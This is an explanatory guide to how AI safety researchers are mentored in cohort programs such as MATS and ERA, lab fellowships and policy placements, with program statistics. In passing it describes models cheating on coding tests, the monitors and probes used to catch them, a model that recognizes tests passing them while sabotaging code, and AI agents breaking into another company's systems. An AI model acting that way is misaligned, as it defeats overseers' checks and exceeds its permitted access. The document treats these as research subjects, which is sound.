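The last question matters because some academics who are willing to supervise safety research are moving to industry.

Current students can often give more useful answers, provided that they can speak privately. Nanda advises applicants to stay away if a supervisor has a great reputation but the students describe a bad experience. They could ask:

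- How much time does the advisor really spend with you, and how often do meetings fall through?
- What do you get from this person that you couldn't get from somebody else?
- What would you change about the way you are supervised?
- Whom do you ask when your code has been broken for two days?
- Has anybody changed topic or left, and how did the advisor react?
- What does the group do when a published result turns out to be wrong?

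## How do cohort programs divide supervision between mentors and research managers?

MATS and several other cohort programs split a doctoral advisor's job between two people. The mentor judges the research, and a research manager does most of the work of noticing when a participant is stuck, behind schedule or miserable.

### A fellow's way through MATS in 2026

Applicants to MATS's autumn 2026 cohort had until 7 June to apply. They applied first to tracks, which are broad areas such as empirical research or policy, and then to as many streams as they liked within the tracks that let them through. MATS could write to their references with its own questions. It banned applicants from using language models on the application unless a particular task allowed it.

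MATS used language models to assess applicants for its summer 2026 cohort, according to an unsigned analysis of its selection data (MATS, 2026). A model first screened out applicants who clearly fell below the minimum, and models then scored the others against rubrics. In the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. Research experience in a field far from the stream's own counted for 60% of its value. Mentors then ranked roughly the top 600 applicants by score.

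How much of a mentor's time Ines gets depends on her stream. The streams on offer for autumn 2026 included these:

| Stream | Time with mentors | Who chooses the project |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center, a theory nonprofit | At least an hour a week, often two or three | Mentor and fellow together |
| Anthropic | Weekly project meetings | Researchers and fellows pitch ideas, and fellows try some out before stating preferences |
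| Scheming in AI models | An hour a week, plus calls on request | Mentors set the direction |
| AI and biosecurity | 30 minutes every Monday and Thursday | Fellow, if the mentor agrees |
| Physical defenses against pathogens | One meeting of 30 to 60 minutes a week | Fellow, from the mentors' short list |

The mentor for the AI and biosecurity stream doesn't quite promise the weekly hour with fellows that MATS tells them to expect, and warns applicants not to count on help with debugging code. In practice, fellows may get more than the minimum. According to MATS, the median fellow in Winter 2023-24 reported two hours of communication with their mentor each week.

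Halfway through, Ines will probably have to submit a research plan. In the Winter 2023-24 version, fellows had to explain which risk from AI their project addressed (20 points), how the work would reduce it (40), and what they would do and produce (40). MATS modelled the plan on an application to the Long-Term Future Fund, a charity that gives grants to individual researchers. Thirty of the 42 fellows who then applied to the fund received grants. The program ends with a symposium. Every fellow used to give a ten-minute talk there, but in the summer of 2025, ten fellows gave talks and everyone presented a poster.

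After that she can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, which most fellows now receive. MATS had accepted 36 of the 63 Winter 2023-24 fellows (57%) when it published that cohort's results. In January 2026, MATS said about 75% of fellows continue, and its autumn announcement promised "over 80%", with a stipend of $7,680 a month. MATS's job advertisement *Extension Program Manager* describes the 70 to 80 people in recent extension cohorts as selected from the strongest fellows, which overstates how selective the extension is if most of the cohort gets in.

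The extension brings a fellowship closer in length to a doctorate. A fellow who stays for the full year of the extension has a mentor for well over a year in total, though they meet less often during the extension. MATS estimates that the extension now accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

To get into the extension, Ines needs her mentor's endorsement and good marks from reviewers who assess her milestones without knowing whose they are. A selection committee receives her application and her mentor's evaluation, and senior staff make the decision, according to MATS's *Program Coordinator, Main Program* (2026). In 2024, MATS also considered whether an outside funder had backed the fellow, which provided a second opinion from someone unconnected to the mentor. Now that the extension is fully funded, MATS has to rely more on the anonymous review for an independent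 opinion.

### What each of them does

Before 2024, MATS had a looser arrangement called Scholar Support. Fellows could book sessions about productivity, planning or their careers, but the staff who ran these sessions rarely met the mentors. Two fellows with the same mentor might see different staff, so nobody noticed if both had the same problem.

In the autumn of 2023, a MATS coordinator in London tried a different arrangement with the mentor Ethan Perez. Each of Perez's fellows had a compulsory weekly check-in covering the project's progress, its main bottlenecks, any need for more computing power, and any feedback for Perez. The coordinator condensed the answers into a weekly report. Perez said these reports provided almost all of the value of his own one-to-one check-ins, and MATS made research management its standard form of support the next winter.

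Suppose that in week five, Ines has spent nine days on a program that labels where her model's reasoning mentions cheating. Her research manager asks what is taking so long. She can't decide whether "let me just make the tests pass" counts as a mention, and she hasn't asked her mentor because the question seems too small. The manager doesn't need to know the answer. He suggests that she put the question at the top of the agenda for her next mentor meeting, with five examples, and asks what she will do if her mentor says the labels aren't worth having. Her mentor is responsible for judging whether they are.

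Research managers also pass on concerns that fellows find awkward to raise with their mentors. One mentor in Winter 2023-24 switched from group meetings to individual ones because his fellows had told their manager they wanted this. Another learned of small dissatisfactions in time to address them at the next meeting, and thought he would otherwise have noticed them much later or not at all. Talking to a manager sometimes also helps fellows notice problems unrelated to research, as when one fellow realized he was almost constantly short of sleep.

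But it is less safe to confide in a manager who reports to the mentor every week. MATS planned for managers to pass on summaries only with the fellow's consent. It also employs community managers to help with mental health and personal conflicts, and tries to keep them out of evaluation where appropriate. Ines might still hesitate to tell her research manager that she is thinking of giving up, because research managers are involved in decisions about extensions.

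The division of work between mentors and research managers also varies. MATS's *Research Manager* (2026), a job advertisement for roles starting in January 2027, asks for two to five years' experience in a mix of project management, people management, research, policy work and mentoring. Someone could qualify without having done technical research, yet the duties include giving feedback on research directions and papers, and some managers have become co-authors. A former engineer in the role might review code, while a former coach might mainly help fellows keep to their plans. With around 300 fellows a year, MATS now has senior research managers who lead teams of other managers.

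### How ERA and others do it

At MATS the mentor comes first and picks the fellow. The Existential Risk Alliance, or ERA, which runs a fellowship in Cambridge, did it the other way round in 2023. Its research managers hired the fellows, helped them to refine their proposals, and then looked for suitable mentors. ERA published an unusually detailed account of how long all this took for each fellow:

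| Research manager's task | Time per fellow |
|---|---|
| Working out how the research would reduce risk, before or early in the fellowship | 2 to 5 hours in total |
| Weekly meeting, including preparation | 1.5 hours a week |
| Comments on drafts and code | Up to 30 minutes a week, plus 1 to 2 hours at the end |
| Discussing ideas and careers | Up to an hour a week |
| Chance conversations and messages | Up to 1.5 hours a week |

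This adds up to between 1.5 and 4.5 hours a week per fellow, or 15 to 43 hours over an eight-week program. A manager with ten fellows who all wanted the maximum would spend 45 hours a week on them, plus any time spent organizing events.

Some of that time was well spent, because the weekly meetings caught bad plans. ERA gives the example of a fellow who planned to use "the existing implementation in the library", and explains in a footnote that the library had no such implementation.

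In ERA's anonymous survey, some fellows also thought the managers were too junior. They felt this made parts of the program less professional, with urgent last-minute messages and no standard way of approaching mentors. Managers often lacked expertise in the fellow's subject, and most fellows found it much more useful to discuss the substance of their research with their mentor. But some said that a manager who did know the subject had profoundly shaped their project. One fellow felt that his manager wasn't very invested in the work, and others wanted more meetings with the mentor and manager together.

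The complaints about expertise partly reflect how ERA set up the job, which it first called "Cause Area Lead". That title implies subject knowledge, while "research manager" does not. ERA says only that a majority of fellows answered the survey, and acknowledges that the unhappier ones may not have.

Other programs divide supervision similarly, but with different workloads. GovAI's governance fellows spend two weeks choosing a project and ten carrying it out, with input from both a supervisor and a research manager. GovAI's *Research Manager (UK Fellowships)* assigns each manager 10 to 15 fellows per cohort. With 15 fellows, ERA's minimum time per fellow would take up more than half of a 40-hour week, and its maximum would take more than the whole week. Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative's *Research Manager, AI Safety* allocates 70% of a full-time job to meetings and feedback. That is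 about 28 hours a week, enough for six fellows at ERA's maximum or 18 at its minimum.

### What is a research manager worth?

After the Winter 2023-24 program, MATS asked fellows how large a grant they would have wanted in place of all their one-to-one meetings with a research manager. The median answer was $1,000 among the 56 of 63 fellows who responded, and $3,000 among mentors. MATS doesn't say how many mentors answered, but the total and the average imply about 15 out of 20 or 23 (MATS gives both figures). These results are more than two years old, and MATS doesn't seem to have published newer ones for research management.

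The fellows' $1,000 valuation of research management is consistent with their other answers. It is about 8% of their stipend, which came to about $12,000 for ten weeks, and the median fellow thought research management had helped them accomplish 10% more. The mentors' $3,000 valuation is odder, because the median mentor reported gaining only four productive hours, which works out to $750 an hour. MATS suggests that mentors have better-paid jobs or value their time more. Mentors may also have valued finding out what was going wrong with their fellows.

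The answers add up to about $184,000. If each manager looks after 10 to 15 fellows, as at GovAI, 63 fellows need four to six managers, who would cost roughly $105,000 to $220,000 for ten weeks at MATS's 2026 salaries in Berkeley. So research management was probably worth roughly what it cost, if people meant what they said, but nobody actually had to choose between the meetings and the money. The estimate also leaves out the managers' pay between cohorts and any benefit to the people who didn't answer.

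Mentors could have done some of the managers' work, but 57% of those who answered said they would probably not have spent the extra time. Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have taken on the work and done it better. The most common criticism of managers, as at ERA, was about their expertise. Of the mentors with research managers, 40% suggested that their manager could have more research experience. MATS promised to make research experience a key factor in hiring.

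### Were mentors the best part?

The fellows in that cohort rated their mentorship 8.1 out of 10 on average, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the program. Half of the others chose their peers.

In MATS's report on a 2024 survey of earlier cohorts, 72% of alumni rated mentorship as the most valuable part of the program or a significant portion of its value, and 82% said the same of their peers. The survey had 72 respondents, 46% of those eligible, so the gap is about seven people. The 54% who didn't respond are a larger source of uncertainty. The true figure for mentorship would be 33% if none of them valued their mentor highly and 87% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the 72% figure is only a rough estimate.

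The same survey suggests that mentors who gave less value generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. This supports the case for a research manager in busy mentors' streams, although a manager can't make up for missing research advice. Peers scored higher than mentors, but many of those peers came to MATS to work with a particular mentor and would have gone elsewhere without one, so the higher score isn't a reason to spend less on mentors.

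Newer surveys are less informative. In January 2026, MATS reported an average rating of 9.4 out of 10 for its latest program, with a median of 10, but did not give separate scores for mentors and research managers. When most ratings are at or near the maximum, they can't show which parts of a program work better than others.

The 2025 alumni survey does ask what helped, and MATS lists how many of the 123 respondents named each benefit:

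| Benefit | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| Stronger resume | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |

Skills are at the top of this table, although the unsigned summary below it says that connections and resumes "dominate the list" and that people name skills less often. The summary makes more sense if resumes, references and connections are added together. Alumni named these 75 times in total, but that counts anyone who ticked all three options three times. Skills also came first in the 2024 survey's question about how MATS had helped people get through job interviews.

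Other parts of the page are harder to believe. It puts 100% of one group of 18 alumni at frontier labs and 94% at AI safety organizations, which is possible only if nearly everyone is counted in both categories. The page includes a warning that respondents were more engaged and successful than average. MATS now says that 75% of all alumni from before 2026 work in the field.

### What mentors' ratings measure

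Mentors also rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the program's mission. These ratings affect who gets an extension, so it matters whether mentors judge each quality separately or base all four ratings on one overall impression.

MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looks for a single underlying score that accounts for as much as possible of the variation in all four. With completely unrelated ratings, the best such score would account for 25%. In the four cohorts from summer 2024 to Winter 2025-26, it accounted for 60% to 69%. For four ratings that are all equally related to each other, the share is

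share = (1 + 3 × correlation) / 4

so these figures imply a typical correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6. A mentor who thinks well of a fellow's research tends to think well of her commitment too.

The page's explanation, the halo effect, in which one good impression influences a rater's other judgments, may be right, but the numbers would look the same if good researchers tended to be good at all four things. Each fellow's research manager could help settle this by serving as a second, independent rater. If managers' ratings of research execution agreed with mentors' ratings of execution but not with mentors' ratings of commitment, the two qualities would have to be at least partly separate. The page also overstates its case by treating every score after the first as too small to interpret, at 10% to 15%, when its own table gives 21% to 23% for the second.

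The average rating has stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 in all four cohorts, even though MATS changed how it selected people. MATS takes this as evidence that selection made little difference. But mentors probably judge each year's fellows against the previous year's, and if so the average would stay at about 7 even if everyone improved.

MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports weak correlations between the grade for a fellow's research plan and their mentor's rating: 0.23 in Winter 2024-25, 0.11 in Summer 2025 and 0.06 in Winter 2025-26. Plan grades also had almost no relation to later publications. A low correlation with mentors' ratings isn't bad in itself, because reviewers who always agreed with mentors would be superfluous. But if the grades predict neither mentors' ratings nor fellows' publications, MATS needs some other reason to believe that they measure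 good research, particularly when it uses them to decide on extensions.

### Near misses and other fair tests

*The Science of Effective Mentorship in STEMM* (National Academies, 2019) calls for measures of mentoring that account for selection bias, but these surveys can't do that because none of them includes anyone who didn't do the program.

MATS could make a better comparison from records it already has, without a lottery, by following people who only just got in and people who only just missed out. The obvious cutoff to use is the score that sent about 600 applicants on to the mentors in summer 2026, since somebody in 590th place is probably much like somebody in 610th.

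Hardly anyone near that line got a place, because mentors ranked almost none of the lowest-scoring people who reached them. If two out of every 100 people just above the line became fellows, and the fellowship raised their chance of a job in the field by 30 percentage points, the whole group above the line would be only 0.6 percentage points more likely to get such a job than the group below it. No study of this size could detect that difference.

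A more promising approach would use the mentors' own rankings. In each stream, MATS could compare the last person to get an offer with the first who didn't, keeping people in their original groups even if someone on the waitlist later got a place. The comparison would slightly favor MATS because the mentor preferred the person who got the offer, but such preferences may not mean much. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* found that test results, education and reviewers' scores explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in how mentors later rated the fellows they had accepted (the page's table contradicts the figure of under 25% in its text). Small samples tend to inflate figures like these.

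Rejected applicants have little reason to fill in a survey, so MATS would have to get jobs and papers from public records for both groups. It has said it looks up its alumni's employers this way. MATS could check mentors' predictions at the same time. In early 2024, mentors thought 43 of the 56 fellows they assessed could write a first-author paper for a top conference within a year if they wanted to, and MATS could now count how many did.

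Like a lottery, a comparison of near misses would test only the program as a whole. To learn what research managers add, MATS could randomly vary their work. For example, it could give half of a cohort weekly meetings and the other half fortnightly ones, or assign managers with research experience to some fellows and managers without it to others. Reviewers who didn't know which group each fellow was in would then grade the final posters. If grades typically differ by about 10 points between fellows, a cohort of 120 would reliably reveal only a difference of 5 points or more, so a modest benefit could go unnoticed. The fellows would also share an office with the managers, so those with fewer meetings could still ask for help outside them.

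## How are new researchers supervised on frontier labs' safety teams?

A researcher at Anthropic can supervise newcomers through MATS, through Anthropic's own fellowship, or as colleagues. He might give the same comment on a plot to a newcomer in any of these groups, but if he knows the idea behind it failed on an unreleased model last month, he may be able to tell only a colleague.

### Fellowships and residencies in 2026

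Anthropic runs a fellowship for safety research, and OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot in April. OpenAI's *Residency 2026* is a temporary job on one of its research teams, not necessarily a safety team. Google DeepMind's *Student Researcher Program* places students with teams across Google, not specifically in safety. All the results in this table come from the companies themselves.

| Program | Length | Who chooses the project | Computing and access | Reported results |
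|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose and shape one | About $15,000 a month, mostly for public models | Over 65% published, over 35% joined Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 | Independent research, with priority for areas OpenAI lists | API credits, no access to internal systems | None yet |
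| OpenAI Residency | 6 months | Residents join a team's work | Residents are employees | Nearly all who perform well get an offer |
| Google Student Researcher Program | 12 to 24 weeks | Students join a host's project | Students work with a host team | None on the program page |

Anthropic's fellows are not employees of the company. They work remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley and London, which their mentors visit. Their computing budget is almost twice the $8,000 a month that MATS gives its autumn 2026 fellows. More than 200 people have taken part since early 2025, and their work includes the TASTE study, which found little agreement among researchers about which proposals were better.

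It isn't clear whether outcomes for Anthropic's fellows have got worse, because the newer figures, which look worse, measure different things. In its advertisement for the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of earlier fellows had produced papers and over 40% had received full-time offers. The newer figures count fellows who published and fellows who joined, so they could leave out someone who had an unpublished draft or turned down an offer.

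It is also hard to say what the mentoring contributed. Anthropic advertised for people interested in working there full-time, then had four months to watch them work. It hired over a third of them, which may reflect good selection as much as good mentoring.

*OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up* (Lazarus, 2025) reported that the company takes around 30 residents a year, that nearly every resident who performs well gets an offer, and that everyone offered a job so far had accepted. These figures don't include how many residents perform well. If 20 of the 30 did and 19 of those got offers, the claim would be true, but 11 residents would still have left without a job there. OpenAI's advertisement says only that "some" residents may be considered for full-time roles, depending on their performance and business needs.

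A Google placement is less of a job trial. Google's *Student Researcher, PhD, Winter/Summer 2026* posting is for students who won't be seeking full-time work right afterwards, so a low number of immediate hires wouldn't mean the placements had failed. According to the posting, hours and remote work depend on the project and host, but the program page lists a minimum of four days a week in a Google office.

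Google DeepMind also supports summer placements in its name at universities. At the University of Cambridge, students on the 2026 scheme spent eight weeks with a researcher from the computer science department and had a doctoral student as a mentor. This may be very good supervision for a beginner, but it doesn't provide experience of working in a frontier lab.

Anthropic and OpenAI promise their fellows close work with mentors, and OpenAI promises its residents "direct mentorship", but neither company commits mentors to a number of hours in its program descriptions. MATS tells its fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentors. Applicants to a company's program may want to ask how often a prospective mentor met with their last fellow.

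Anthropic has since added a program for senior people, such as professors, founders and experienced engineers. It pays these residents the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year, compared with about $200,000 for fellows, and pairs each with a mentor for six weeks to six months. Anthropic reasons that such people can often already frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing, so they mainly need to learn about AI. This would save years of training if research judgment carries over from physics or software to alignment, but nobody has shown that it does. Ethan Perez, Samuel Marks and Sara Price are listed as possible mentors for both programs, so residents may take some of the time that fellows would have had. But a professor who stays in the field could be supervising others within a year or two.

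### A new employee's first months

Suppose Ines finishes a fellowship and joins a lab's safety team. This example illustrates how teams can bring someone in, but teams differ, and it doesn't describe any particular company's procedure.

A new researcher's first project should be small, with a roughly known answer, because on an open-ended project she couldn't easily tell a discovery from a mistake. She might get three weeks to run the team's existing cheating test on a newer model. If the previous model cheated on 8% of tasks and her result for the new one is 70%, something is probably broken, and she will learn a lot about the team's systems while she looks for the problem.

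During her first week, a new researcher would pair with a colleague, working on the same code together. She would see him read 20 of the model's answers before looking at the average score, and ask him why. He may not have thought of this as a skill, just as the laser builders Harry Collins studied had not thought about the length of their electrical leads. A fellow who meets her mentor once a week sees much less of how the mentor works.

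A colleague reviews Ines's code before it goes into the shared codebase. Somebody should also review the experiment, because bug-free code can still run a pointless test. Before she uses a week's computing budget, a reviewer might ask which result would change her plans, and whether the wording of the tasks reveals to the model that it is being tested.

New researchers can read the team's shared research notes to learn what it has already tried. One may find that a colleague had the same idea and dropped it because two people couldn't agree on the labels. Such failures rarely appear in papers, so an outsider might spend a month repeating this one.

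Ines's manager may not be her technical mentor. The manager decides what she works on and assesses her performance, while a more experienced colleague answers her questions about the research. This resembles the split between research managers and mentors in cohort programs, except that the manager now influences her pay, so she may find it easier to admit to the mentor that she is lost. The manager and mentor can also disagree. For example, the manager may need a working monitor before a release, while the mentor thinks Ines should first find out why it misses some cases. The manager will normally win, so it helps if the two talk directly rather than through Ines.

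OpenAI's residency also has new researchers learn by doing a team's real work. OpenAI created it ahead of a first cohort in April 2022, moving away from the curriculum-based learning of its earlier programs. Jonathan Ward, a former participant in those programs who was about to join the Alignment team, said that a mentor, access to infrastructure and the community around him had helped him "acquire a research taste" and reach interesting questions much faster. Christine McLeavey, another former participant who later managed a different team, said she learned a great deal from being around such good researchers. OpenAI chose both accounts to recruit people, so its announcement would have left out anyone who had struggled to get a mentor's time.

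### Research roles and production roles

What Ines learns also depends on whether she works in research or production, which the employers MATS interviewed in late 2025 described as distinct roles at frontier labs. Researchers look for and test new ways to make models safer. People in production roles build those ideas into a system that millions of people use. A change that reduces harmful answers must not make the model worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right.

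Suppose Ines has built a monitor that catches 90% of cheating and wrongly flags 2% of honest work. On a research test with 500 cheats and 500 honest solutions, it raises 460 alarms, of which 450 are correct. Now suppose the company runs it on a million coding tasks a day, and the model cheats on 0.5% of them:

- It catches 4,500 of the 5,000 cheats.
- It also flags 19,900 of the 995,000 honest solutions.
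- Only 18% of its alarms are correct.

The monitor is as accurate as before, but people would soon ignore it. A production engineer has to reduce the false alarms, decide what should happen after an alarm, and keep the monitor fast and cheap. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind stressed in his interview with 80,000 Hours that a monitor that doubles the cost of running Gemini, Google's main model, doubles the budget Google needs for it. This is one reason he likes probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal activity. In his team's experiments, probes could often tell that a request was harmful even when a user had tricked the model into answering it. But few people had had a chance to try to defeat the probes, and he said that how well they would hold up in production was a crucial question.

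According to MATS's report, nobody can study this work outside a frontier lab. Outsiders can't see real users' requests, other teams' requirements, or what breaks after a change. The work also requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to develop. Labs therefore fill most production roles with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems. Fellows from outside programs have a better chance of getting a research role, particularly if they have a specialty such as evaluating language models.

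Some of the employers suggested letting fellows work on a large shared codebase, where they would propose changes and deal with changes from other people. This could teach Ines to navigate code she didn't write, but not how millions of users behave.

Research by fellows can end up in production. One Anthropic fellow developed a method for blocking whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples. Anthropic says the method became a key component of the stricter protections it calls ASL-3.

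### Access to experts, and its price

The main advantage of a lab is that help is close by. A new researcher can ask a question in the morning and have a working experiment by lunch, on a model they couldn't afford to run independently. If each question had to wait for a weekly meeting, ten questions that each depended on the previous answer would take ten weeks. The researcher may also be able to test whether their results hold for the newest models.

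In return, she gives up much of her freedom to choose what to work on. Anthropic says its staff work as a single team on a few large research efforts, which it prefers to smaller, more specific puzzles. A beginner who would have picked a bad problem may lose little by this. But someone who always works on her team's problems gets less practice at finding her own, which employers told MATS was the hardest skill to develop.

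Companies also change their priorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) notes that OpenAI publicized its fellowship hours after *The New Yorker* reported that the company had dissolved two safety teams, superalignment and AGI readiness. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI created the fellowship in response, since a program with mentors, offices and an application process takes much more than a few hours to organize. When a team is dissolved, a junior researcher can lose her manager, mentor and project in the same week.

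Incidents can also take senior researchers away from the people they supervise. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. OpenAI assigned the safety researcher Tomek Korbak to work with METR, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Such work may be the most useful thing a safety researcher can do that month, but it leaves less time for supervision. A mentor's two-week absence takes up more than a tenth of a four-month fellowship, but only about 4% of the first year of a new employee, who also has other colleagues to ask. Neither the companies nor their fellows have published figures on how often mentors are called away like this.

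### What lab mentors can share with outsiders

A lab researcher who mentors someone outside the company can comment on the mentee's plans, code and drafts, teach published methods, suggest research questions and write a reference. The mentor generally can't share unreleased models, internal code or results the company wants to keep secret. OpenAI doesn't give its safety fellows internal access, and Anthropic's fellows mainly use open models and services that anyone can buy.

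This still allows for very good projects. Two Anthropic fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, worked with Anthropic researchers Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey on tools that partly trace the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They released the tools publicly, so other researchers can use them on supported models. The mentors could share what they knew about the method without the fellows needing access to Anthropic's models.

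Secrecy causes more trouble when a mentor's advice depends on something he can't mention. Ines's project depends on models continuing to write out their reasoning. According to the Journal, employees of AI companies were discussing efforts in the summer of 2026 to build models that could reason for longer while writing less of it down. If her mentor knew that his company was about to switch to such models, he would have good reason to steer her toward another question. But he could only tell her that he was less excited about written reasoning than he used to be. She couldn't check his argument or learn from it, and might conclude that her experiments were bad.

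Companies guard the designs of their models especially closely. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in autumn 2026, it told employees to share information with them except for some categories, including model architectures. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI's pilot for outside evaluators appears much more restrictive than the employee-level access its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. A fellow working on her first paper probably doesn't get to see more than these evaluators, whose job is to check the company.

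Mentors may also hold back more than the rules require. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports a company statement that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never shared confidential information outside the company. Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties, and he wants companies to write clear rules for contact with auditors. He has a stake in the dispute, which wasn't about mentoring. Still, a researcher who isn't sure what he may tell an auditor probably isn't sure what he may tell a mentee either, and it is easier to say nothing to a mentee than to an auditor.

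A lab mentor can avoid some of these problems by choosing a project that a mentee can finish and publish using only public models. He can also tell her in the first week which subjects he can't discuss, so she doesn't mistake his silence for a judgment of her work. She would also benefit from a second advisor outside the company who can tell her plainly why he thinks an idea will fail.

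## How does mentoring work in AI governance and policy?

AI governance covers the rules and institutions that shape how companies and governments build and use AI. A technical mentor can help Ines find out whether her test for cheating works. If she wants a law requiring companies to run such tests, she also needs to know which committee would write it, which agency could enforce it, who will object, and whether anyone in government has time for it this year. People in AI governance learn much of this from someone who has worked inside the institutions involved.

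### What a policy mentor passes on

MATS interviewed employers in late 2025 and reports that those hiring for governance roles mainly found candidates lacking in knowledge of policy and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or what powers regulators have. Only some of the 23 interviews were about governance, and MATS doesn't say how many, so this is the opinion of a small group.

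A newcomer can learn from a textbook that Congress writes laws and agencies carry them out. A mentor can add that Congress may create a testing office in one bill and never fund it, because it approves funding separately. An experienced official will therefore ask how the office will be funded before asking how its tests will work.

Mentors also know whom to consult. The aide who drafts a bill may matter more than the famous professor who signs a letter about it, and she is more likely to respond to an introduction from someone she trusts. Belonging to a program can also help. In a testimonial in ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, a 2023 fellow credits the program with giving them "the time and legitimacy to speak to experts".

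Outsiders can't easily learn timing from old reports, because people rarely publish their reasons for dropping a proposal. A proposal with no chance in March may pass in October because an accident has made the news, or because a bill that has to pass needs a section on AI. A mentor who expects such an opening can tell a mentee to have two paragraphs of legal text ready.

MATS's interviewees also stressed social skills. In their experience, successful candidates build relationships with people who disagree with them, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes, while some strong analysts struggle with all of this. Working this way may feel unnatural to a researcher who is used to arguing until one side is proved right, but she may need a staffer who opposes her on testing to support a whistleblower protection bill a few months later.

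Much of this knowledge is tacit. The interviewees recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, and MATS's report calls this far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. They may be right, but nobody measured the difference, and people who learned their jobs in government may value experience like their own.

### Papers and placements

In a research fellowship, a mentor guides a fellow's work on a paper. According to *DC Summer Fellowship 2026*, GovAI's fellows in Washington choose their own topics and meet their supervisor every week. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, more often fits fellows into work their supervisor is already doing. In *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027*, IAPS promises feedback on methods and on drafting for a policy audience. The fellowship also has an applied track for people who would rather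 run workshops or help with memos than write a report.

The mentee sometimes knows more about government than the mentor does. Yvette Bourcicot, a former IAPS fellow, had worked in national security and technology policy for more than two decades before her fellowship, most recently in a senior Army post. A young AI researcher could teach someone like her a lot about AI, but she would already know how the Pentagon makes decisions.

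ERA's *About the Fellowship* describes a ten-week program, and an ERA hiring notice says its mentors come from organizations such as RAND, GovAI and the UK's AI Security Institute. One mentor listed in MATS's *Policy and Governance*, who works on auditing and evaluation standards, offers weekly meetings but wants fellows who can complete a paper on their own. That stream is probably a better fit for someone who has already written a policy paper than for a beginner.

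In a placement, a fellow works in an office, and the person who runs her part of it supervises her. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, pays people with technical expertise to work in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), a repost of Horizon's announcement, describes the steps for the 2027 cohort. Fellows train part-time from January to March, with some training in memo writing, and look for a host in April and May. Once the placement starts, the host fully supervises and directs their work. Junior fellows can work only at think tanks.

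TechCongress does something similar for Congress alone. Fellows report directly to a senior staffer, such as a legislative director, according to a TechCongress job posting (2026). They may write legislation, prepare hearings and explain technology to members. The staffer may know a lot about Congress but very little about AI, which is a good reason to want a fellow.

| Program | Length | Regular supervision | Published outcomes |
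|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI seasonal fellowships | 3 months | Supervisor weekly, plus program staff | About 60% of alumni in longer-term AI governance roles a year later |
| IAPS | 3 months | Mentor and manager weekly | Over half of the last cohort extended by 4 to 12 weeks; names alumni's employers but gives no rate |
| ERA | 10 weeks | Mentor, plus research management | Over 120 researchers supported in five years, including through conferences |
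| MATS policy streams | 10 weeks | Mentor weekly in the auditing stream | 75% of all earlier alumni in the field, not only those in policy |
| Horizon | 6 months for junior fellows, 12 for others, renewable | Host office | Nearly 100% find a host; over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles |
| TechCongress | 10 months early-career, 12 months mid-career | Senior staffer | 30 of 123 fellows had become full-time congressional staff by mid-2025 |

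The programs report all of these outcomes themselves and count different things. Horizon's 90% includes any full-time job in policy or government, while TechCongress's 24% leaves out a fellow who moved to an agency. Horizon's matching rate is also less surprising given that Horizon pays the fellow's salary, so the office gets a full-time expert for free.

Admission is also very selective. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 18,000 applications and 81 seasonal fellows for that year, although its director's letter gives the number of fellows as 74. If all the applications were for the seasonal fellowships, fewer than one in 200 applicants got in, so selection may explain much of the 60%.

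The two models can also be combined. GovAI hosts research scholars for a year (15 in 2025) and lends some of its people to institutions such as the UK's technology department and the OECD. A scholar on loan can learn how the institution works and still have colleagues at GovAI who understand the research.

### One memo, two supervisors

Suppose Ines writes an eight-page memo arguing that Congress should require independent testing of the most capable models before release. Most of the memo explains how to test whether a model will sabotage the code it writes. Her main technical point is sound. If a model sabotages nothing in 300 tests, its true sabotage rate could still be about 1%, the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. If it did a million coding tasks a day, that rate would mean 10,000 acts of sabotage daily. She concludes that independent testers should run much larger tests.

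A research mentor would accept the arithmetic but question the conclusions. With 30,000 clean tests, the limit would fall to 0.01%, or 100 acts of sabotage a day, but only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use. A model that recognizes tests could pass any number of them. Ines also goes from saying the tests are too small to saying somebody independent should run them. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because companies could run larger tests themselves, or outside auditors could check the companies' methods.

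The mentor asks her to compare these options on cost, access to models, and what happens when a model fails. He sends her to talk to someone who runs evaluations at a company, someone who runs them for a government, and a critic who thinks compulsory testing would mainly protect large companies from small competitors. Six weeks later she has a 20-page report with a narrower conclusion, that auditors should check how companies design their tests.

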